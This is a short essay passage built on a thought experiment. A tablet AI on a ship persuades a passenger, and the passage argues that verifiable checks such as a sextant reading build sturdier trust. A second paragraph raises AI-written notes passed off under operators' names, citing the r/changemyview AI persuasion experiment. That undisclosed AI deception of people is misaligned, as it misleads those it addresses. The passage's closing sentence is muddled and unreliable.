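She would be harder to win back if the tablet had led her to something she could check without it. It could explain how to hold a sextant, suggest which two stars to measure and show each step of the arithmetic so that she could redo it on paper. She would still be relying on the tablet to choose a sensible test, but she could ask a human navigator whether it had. Her confidence in the turn would then rest on an angle she had read herself. By the earlier figures, one such measurement would move her confidence from 1 percent to about 48 percent, about thirteen times as far as the tablet's word would.

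The operators would also have to disclose when the tablet was speaking for them. The r/changemyview experiment showed how angry people can become when they learn that they have unknowingly been arguing with an AI. If the operators signed their own names to notes the tablet had written and slipped them under cabin doors, the ship's system could truthfully tell the passengers that a machine was deceiving them.
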